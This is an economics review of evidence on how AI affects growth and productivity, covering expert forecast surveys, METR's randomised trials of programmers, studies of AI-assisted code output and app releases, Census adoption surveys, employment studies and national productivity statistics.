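Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed four groups for the Forecasting Research Institute: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents gave written reasons for their forecasts.

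The survey by Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI capability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous AI researchers finish in months or days projects that would have taken years, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents were also reminded that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that businesses might be slow to use it.

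On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–29, no assumption | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, no assumption | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
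| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median estimate is close to explosive growth, even if AI outperforms people at most work. The economists' estimate of 3.5% is below the average of about 4.1% for 1951 to 1973, though growth per person could be higher than it was then because the population is growing more slowly.

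Economists are more optimistic than Acemoglu. Their forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions, most of which expect about 2%. Their median is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so they think moderate AI progress would add about 0.6 points a year to growth, while Acemoglu's GDP ranges imply less than 0.2. They also expect people to use generative AI for 10% of their working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. This suggests that many of them would consider Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks too low, although the two measures are different.

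Respondents had to take rapid AI progress as given, so doubts about AI's capabilities can't explain much of the gap between these forecasts and explosive growth. Their reasons were mostly about the economy. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, some thought social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth.

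If sixty economists expect a long delay because electricity took decades, a survey of their views adds little to what we already know from the history of electricity. The survey does show that the argument from precedent persuades people who study growth professionally.

Some of the answers for 2050 are also hard to reconcile with the scenario. By then, AI would have been better than people at most tasks, and as cheap as people, for about twenty years. Yet economists expect 6% unemployment and expect people to do 38% of their work without help from generative AI. They also expect office and analytical jobs to keep their present share of the workforce, about a fifth. Perhaps law, custom and customers' preferences would protect that much human work, but some respondents may have pictured a less capable AI than the one described. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the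 scenario mostly assumed slower progress in robotics.

The survey also has no growth forecast for 2030 to 2044, when a compressed transition would be most likely to occur. The first forecast covers 2025 to 2029, but the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, and most of that AI would not yet exist in those years. The second covers 2045 to 2049. An economy that grew very fast in the 2030s and had slowed by 2045 would be consistent with every number in the table. Karger and colleagues estimate that GDP in 2050 would be 25% higher in the rapid scenario, but they get this by drawing a straight line between the two forecast periods. The economists' written reasons suggest that few of them expected a burst of growth in the 2030s, though it would have been better to ask them directly.

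### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29, meaning the overall spread of possible outcomes. About 84% came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For 2045–49, the shares from these two kinds of disagreement were 19% and 0.3%.

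They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it will become. Cunningham (2025) had compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists think AI progress makes little difference to growth. Suppose two of them disagree by ten percentage points about the chance of the rapid scenario. If they both think it would add 1 point to growth, their forecasts differ by 0.1 points. If they both thought it would add 20 points, the same disagreement would make their forecasts differ by 2 points, and beliefs about AI would account for far more of the variance. The result therefore would not apply to a debate with people who expect explosive growth.

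Karger's team and Cunningham can both be right, because they looked at different forecasts. Most published estimates, such as Acemoglu's, don't cover AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so they are of little use for predicting its effects. The economists in the survey did consider such AI and still forecast modest growth. The survey forecasts are the more serious objection to a rapid transition, because better models alone would not make them obsolete.

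The economists' 3.5% estimate doesn't rule out explosive growth under full automation. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, and robots can "assist" in homes and factories. Growth models with strong bottlenecks give very different results depending on whether AI automates most tasks or all of them. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Erdil and Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Much of the difference between the two estimates may come from the different scenarios they assume.

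### How much weight the panels deserve

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and 147 (3%) completed it. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, and 63% had never published in one of the five leading economics journals, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, refers to "top economists". As a group, the 69 were younger and less often cited than the economists invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to most results, but it can't correct for other differences between people who are willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and people who aren't.

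Respondents also saw a chart of historical data beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the forecasts to the past. American growth has never been close to explosive for a whole decade, so such a chart could make a forecast of explosive growth look unreasonable.

Earlier panels have tended to underestimate AI's capabilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI specialist said 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If panels still underestimate AI, the 14% probability that economists gave the rapid scenario is too low.

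Correcting that mistake would hardly change their growth forecasts, because their median forecast for the late 2040s is only 3.5% growth even assuming rapid progress. Some evidence for this comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions specialists repeatedly over three years. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the main survey did, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

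The growth forecasts have no comparable record yet, since the first period they cover ends in 2029. If AI progress turns out to be slow or moderate, nobody will be able to check these economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario. Other surveys offer little more to test. When the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked leading economists in 2025 whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade, most agreed that it would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much.

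## Experiments and workplace studies of AI's effect on output

In his estimate, Acemoglu counts all the labour that AI saves on a task as a gain for the economy. He took his figures for the savings from early studies of single tasks, which can't show how much the saved time increases the output of finished products. Software is the best field in which to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work, from the first line of code to the app that people download.

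### Trials of single tasks

Most of the 14% gain in the customer-support study that Acemoglu used went to less experienced workers, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In customer support, a resolved problem is more or less the finished product, so few later stages could erase the gain. With code, somebody has to test it, a colleague usually has to review it, and the team has to release it before anyone can use it.

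*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which covered more of this process. Sixteen programmers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to write. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

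Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

The measured time included any changes reviewers asked for, so the trial tested how long it took to get code accepted as well as written. Screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so METR would have reported a large gain if it had counted lines instead of hours.

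Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI little to add, and the projects were large and had strict standards. The result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals range from a substantial time saving to a 9% slowdown, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

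METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take a person twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger. But a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

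Randomised trials are still the best way to isolate the effect of AI, because AI use is assigned at random. But they take months to run and publish, and the tools change in the meantime. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about experts using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but little evidence about the agents of late 2026. A more basic problem, seen in METR's second trial, is that trials need people willing to work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI. This last change would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit for the group without AI.

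Asking people about their work with AI, or examining records of it, is easier than running an experiment. METR (2026) used such records to estimate that, in January 2026, seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR calls this a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. One reason is that people take on different work when AI makes it faster to do. For example, a researcher hasn't gained three days if AI saves her three days on a dashboard she would never have built by hand.

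For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work separately from its speed. According to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up, so neither number is very reliable. The gap between them is more informative because it suggests that even people enthusiastic about AI think much of the extra speed goes into less valuable work.

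### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A merged pull request is a set of code changes that has been submitted for checking and added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without usage limits.

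In early 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI's share of this increase is less clear. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

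The 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Treating adoption as a single step gives an average gain of about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and one method's result isn't clearly different from zero. The true effect could also be larger than 1.46, because removing company-wide trends also removes much of the benefit of better models, which reached everyone at about the same time. The company also had no clean group without AI, since about a third of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

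A pull request can contain an important new feature or a few lines that nobody needed. Counting them also leaves out design, meetings and mentoring. Since the company had made the count a target, developers might simply have split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign of this:

- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.
- New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole.
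- Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

AI often writes longer code than necessary, and some of the additional fixes may have repaired bugs that AI had introduced. The researchers say that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

The biggest change was in review. The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. When people reviewed AI-written changes, approval took about 20% longer than for the same developers' other changes of similar size. He and colleagues conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck once code takes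 little effort to write.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. This may partly explain why METR's experts, who worked on projects about ten years old, gained so little from AI. It also suggests that organisations with a lot of old software will gain more slowly than this company, which had many new projects and paid for as much AI as its developers wanted. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

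### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI beyond this stage, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a complete pull request.

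Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Many people who seem not to use AI today are probably using it privately, so comparing adopters with them would understate the effect. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

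| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 |

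Developers who use all three tools make about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues give no separate release figure for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Excluding those agents, the comparison is between about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

To explain the pattern, they use a version of the weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If that effort stays fixed and the earlier stage produces A times as much, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

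(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that 1% more material from the previous stage raises output by about 0.75%. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Demirer and colleagues chose both values to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code.

Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to that increase gives 1.54 times as many files, and applying it again gives 1.30 times as many commits. Three more steps give 1.09 times as many releases, close to the observed 1.10. Even with unlimited code at the start, the same steps increase releases by less than 10%. In this model, autocomplete has therefore already produced almost all the increase in releases that faster code-writing alone could produce. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must be helping with later stages as well.

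The elasticity of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy, and it has the advantage of coming from data on AI. But it depends on two numbers fitted to a few stages in one industry. The formula also assumes that programmers don't use the time they save to do more reviewing and releasing.

Some of the decline from one row of the table to the next may also reflect differences in who is counted. The percentages are averages of individual gains, and small producers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made less than one a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter. If each quarter is weighted by its activity, the overall rise works out to about 70% instead of 109%. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted AI, who are probably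 more active than most. These differences can't explain the whole decline, because even the most active quarter's 62% rise in commits is about three times the 20% rise in releases, and Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline among developers at different levels of activity.

Using controls from a year earlier could overstate a tool's effect, because people may adopt a new tool just as they are about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, and the whole rise is far below the 109% for interactive agents. The 23% is about the same size as the AI tools' effect on releases, but Docker's effect on releases was much smaller.

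Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code in a popular programming language) in the United States. Yet they estimate that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes presumably replaces code that people would have written anyway, so AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much extra software it produces.

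Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone uses the additional software. Developers used to add 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store, and by April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. New apps on Google's store and new extensions for the Chrome browser increased too, though less sharply. But total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores, as measured by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of ratings. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

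The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. They could still be useful if the added variety let each person find an app that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because such apps should attract at least a modest audience. That seems too strong, since an app written for a small club may be very useful to its members and never get ten ratings. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a count of new apps misses improvements to old ones. People have limited time for apps, so even much better ones would mostly take users from each other. Flat downloads are good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of new hits, but weaker evidence that the extra software is worthless.

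### Whether the later stages are speeding up

If AI takes over reviewing, testing and releasing code as well as writing it, the losses at these stages could shrink. The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway towards this in about a year, with AI systems reviewing most of its code by April 2026. Pull requests piled up in 2025, and at the worst point the slowest tenth took more than 66 hours to go from first commit to merge. The delay shortened in early 2026.

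However, people hadn't become faster at reviewing. For pull requests on which a reviewer commented, the same measure was about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company saved time by letting more code skip this kind of review. That is progress only if the review wasn't catching much, and the evidence on this is mixed. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were not disproportionately busy with fixes after submitting AI-written code. But He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

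*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports more worrying figures from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineers' work. Among 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams, individual gains had persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures can't show that AI caused the bugs. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the number of undone changes typically stays flat, as it did at one well-run company.

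Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and finished software to narrow as AI takes on later stages. Their results support this only in part. With autocomplete, the percentage gain in pull requests was about 30% as large as the gain in commits, and with interactive agents it was about 60% as large. For releases, the ratio fell from 28% with autocomplete to 19% with agents, because agents doubled the gain in releases but increased the gain in commits by even more. The figures for agents come from developers who adopted them in 2025, and releases take time to respond, so newer agents may do better.

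The two teams also differ over why gains grow after people adopt AI, which affects how fast other firms could follow. Demirer and colleagues mostly credit better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't change, saw no similar rise. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

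If better models are the main cause of the gains, every user can benefit soon after each release, but if practice matters more, each firm needs months of its own, however good the models become. The company took ten months to roughly double its pull requests, with unlimited tools and an order from its leadership. That is much faster than the decades factories needed to get the full benefit of electric motors, but pull requests only count code changes, and nobody has shown that the company's customers received twice as much useful software.

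## Adoption surveys, employment records and national statistics

Software is a small part of the economy, so economists use surveys of firms, payroll records and official productivity figures to see whether AI is changing the rest. By late 2026, about a quarter of American firms said they used AI, and output per hour was growing at about 2% a year, a respectable but not unusual rate.

### How many firms use AI

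The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

This wording left out many uses of AI. The Economic Innovation Group points out that a firm might use AI to write marketing material or organise its tax records without using it to produce anything. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to 17.3%. Most of that increase must come from the new question, so the two series can't be joined into one curve.

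Under the new wording, healthcare's AI use has grown steadily, and faster since early May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the full series, which rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.5% in early May 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It gained 2.2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22.

The bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new version, which explains that the term used to be AI. The share answering yes dipped to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% when the wording changed, though nobody has established why. Excluding those answers,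 the calculated share using AI rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the dip probably doesn't mean that firms were giving up AI.

An earlier apparent dip in AI use at large companies was also misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that showed use falling from about 14% to 12%. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use at firms with at least 250 employees had risen, on the broader wording, from about 30% in early 2026 to about 41% in October. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees it was between 21% and 23%.

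Other surveys give very different figures for roughly the same months, mainly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the bureau's figure that gives more weight to large employers.

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
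| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who used it daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
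| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses any kind of AI | 78% |

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's headline figure therefore mostly describes very small businesses, and the figures for workers are more useful for judging how fast the economy might change. But the 54% and 78% figures are upper limits on access, because they would count all 10,000 employees of a bank even if only its programmers used AI.

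FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data are spending records from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, so "all businesses" is too broad. They also leave out free tools and AI built into other software.

AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 34% in finance and 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Construction firms, hotels and restaurants are the least likely of Ramp's customers to pay for AI. These industries are among the most likely weak links in the growth models.

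### Why revenue has grown so much faster

AI companies' figures suggest much faster diffusion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, was about $100 million in 2023, and the company announced $30 billion in spring 2026.

Later figures are unconfirmed. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites one unnamed source for the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) also relies on unnamed sources. If both figures are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output.

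Revenue can grow this fast while the number of firms using AI grows slowly, because revenue also depends on how much each customer uses and the price. If 40% more firms use AI and each spends five times as much, revenue rises sevenfold. A programmer who runs several coding agents all day uses far more computing than a manager who asks a chatbot to improve an email. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that coding accounted for 36% of the use of Anthropic's Claude app, the largest share of any kind of work. Allen suggests that a few areas such as software engineering could use enough AI to justify the industry's investment. Revenue could then keep rising steeply even if most offices changed little.

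Some of one AI company's growth also comes from taking business from its rivals. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off after 2025, and Anthropic overtook it as the provider with the most paying businesses.

Most people who use AI at work still use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau's supplementary questions, 57% of firms that used AI had it in only one to three business functions.

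Small firms show the same gap between using AI and integrating it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so the 86% is hard to generalise. The 15% is more informative, because full integration was uncommon even in this group.

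Larger companies are expanding their use of AI agents, but this hasn't clearly raised profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 80% of all respondents to the survey said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, essentially the same as the year before.

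The 37% comes from a yes-or-no question, so it could stay flat even if firms already profiting from AI began to profit much more. ITPro reports that a group McKinsey calls high performers now describe a significant effect on earnings. The flat share is better evidence that the benefits are spreading slowly than that they are small.

AI companies' revenue is good evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, but a poor guide to how much more the economy produces. If a firm pays $100 for AI that saves it $100 of labour, the AI company's revenue rises by $100 but the firm is no better off. Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday, on the other hand, gets a benefit that GDP leaves out.

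### Jobs and pay

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total headcount over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said headcount had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

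Employers' survey answers may miss some of AI's effect on employment, since an employer who decides not to replace a junior analyst who leaves may not attribute that decision to AI. Payroll and tax records avoid this problem but have other limitations.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to government data on pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had taken up chatbots with workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

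The Danish data are strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay by 2024, but weaker evidence about output. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of such gains reached workers' pay, which implies a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%. A rise that small would be almost impossible to detect. Employers may have kept the rest of the gain, or workers may have spent the saved time on less urgent tasks. The data also end before coding agents became common.

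Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found more sign of change among young Americans. Their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), uses monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers in less exposed ones, after removing changes that affected everyone at a given firm. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found young workers' employment in these jobs 19% below that of their peers.

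The timing fits AI, but also other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022. Technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. Removing firm-wide changes helps rule out some of these explanations, since a company short of money would presumably cut back on all kinds of staff, but it doesn't help if companies respond to hard times mainly by hiring fewer juniors in the kinds of office job that AI can do. The Stanford team found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, which makes the pandemic-hiring explanation less convincing but doesn't rule out interest rates.

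The American and Danish results are compatible because the American decline comes mostly from reduced hiring, which Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workers' pay is poorly suited to detect. The Stanford result is also compatible with what employers told the Census Bureau. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up about 2% of all workers, a 19% gap amounts to less than 0.4% of total employment, even if AI caused all of it. That could be a serious loss for the people affected, but it is a small change in the economy as a whole.

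### Productivity in the national accounts

Output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports the increase within the quarter as an annual rate. It also reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

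Economists disagree about how much of this improvement comes from AI. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect was becoming visible, citing productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025. The official figure, published in March, was 2.2%. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attributes the growth largely to recovery from a slump around 2022, when firms hired so many people that output per hour fell.

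The annual figures favour the second view. CME Group gives productivity growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Growth was highest in 2024, when only about one firm in twenty used AI to produce goods or services, and it slowed as more firms adopted AI. Also, about three of the nearly seven years since the end of 2019 came before ChatGPT's release.

AI could still account for part of the increase. Narayanan estimated from hours of use that generative AI had raised labour productivity by at most 0.875 percentage points in total. Even if all of that had come within two years, it would have added a little over 0.4 points a year, while the growth rate rose by 0.7 points. His lowest estimate would have added less than 0.1 points a year.

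Workers' share of economic output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts a falling share when machines take over more tasks. But the share has been falling gradually since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause of the long decline, and how much it contributed to the latest fall is unclear.

Early productivity figures are also unreliable. When the bureau published its third-quarter data, it raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. Growth also varies a lot from year to year, which limits how much anyone can learn from a few years of data. If that ordinary variation has a standard deviation of one percentage point and AI adds half a point to annual growth, it would take about 16 years for the average increase to reach two standard errors. An increase of five points would pass that threshold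 in the first year.

National statistics are therefore a poor way to tell whether Acemoglu's small estimate or Aghion and Bunel's larger one is right, but they should reveal explosive growth, and so far they show none. People who expect a compressed transition can fairly reply that they never expected it to start before AI contributed as much to research as humans do, but this also means that present productivity figures don't support their view.

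### The productivity J-curve

Productivity might look flat even while firms are already preparing for large gains from AI. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this could happen. Firms must reorganise to benefit from a new general-purpose technology. This work is a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly count the wages firms pay for it without counting what it produces.

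Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm moves five of them to reorganising the business around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although those five people are building something valuable. Two years later they finish and return to production, and everyone makes 10% more than before, so output is 110. Measured productivity is now about 16% above its low point, which exaggerates the improvement because the reorganisation work was never counted as output. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

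Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

Some direct evidence shows the same pattern for AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), used Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production first became less productive, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster. Counting only survivors probably makes AI look more beneficial than it was, because firms that reorganised badly and closed drop out of the comparison. The technology was also mostly older than language models, which need much less equipment.

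Firms using language models face some of these hidden costs. Appel and colleagues found that a model needs the right information about the firm to do complicated work, and suggest that some companies may first have to modernise their data at considerable expense.

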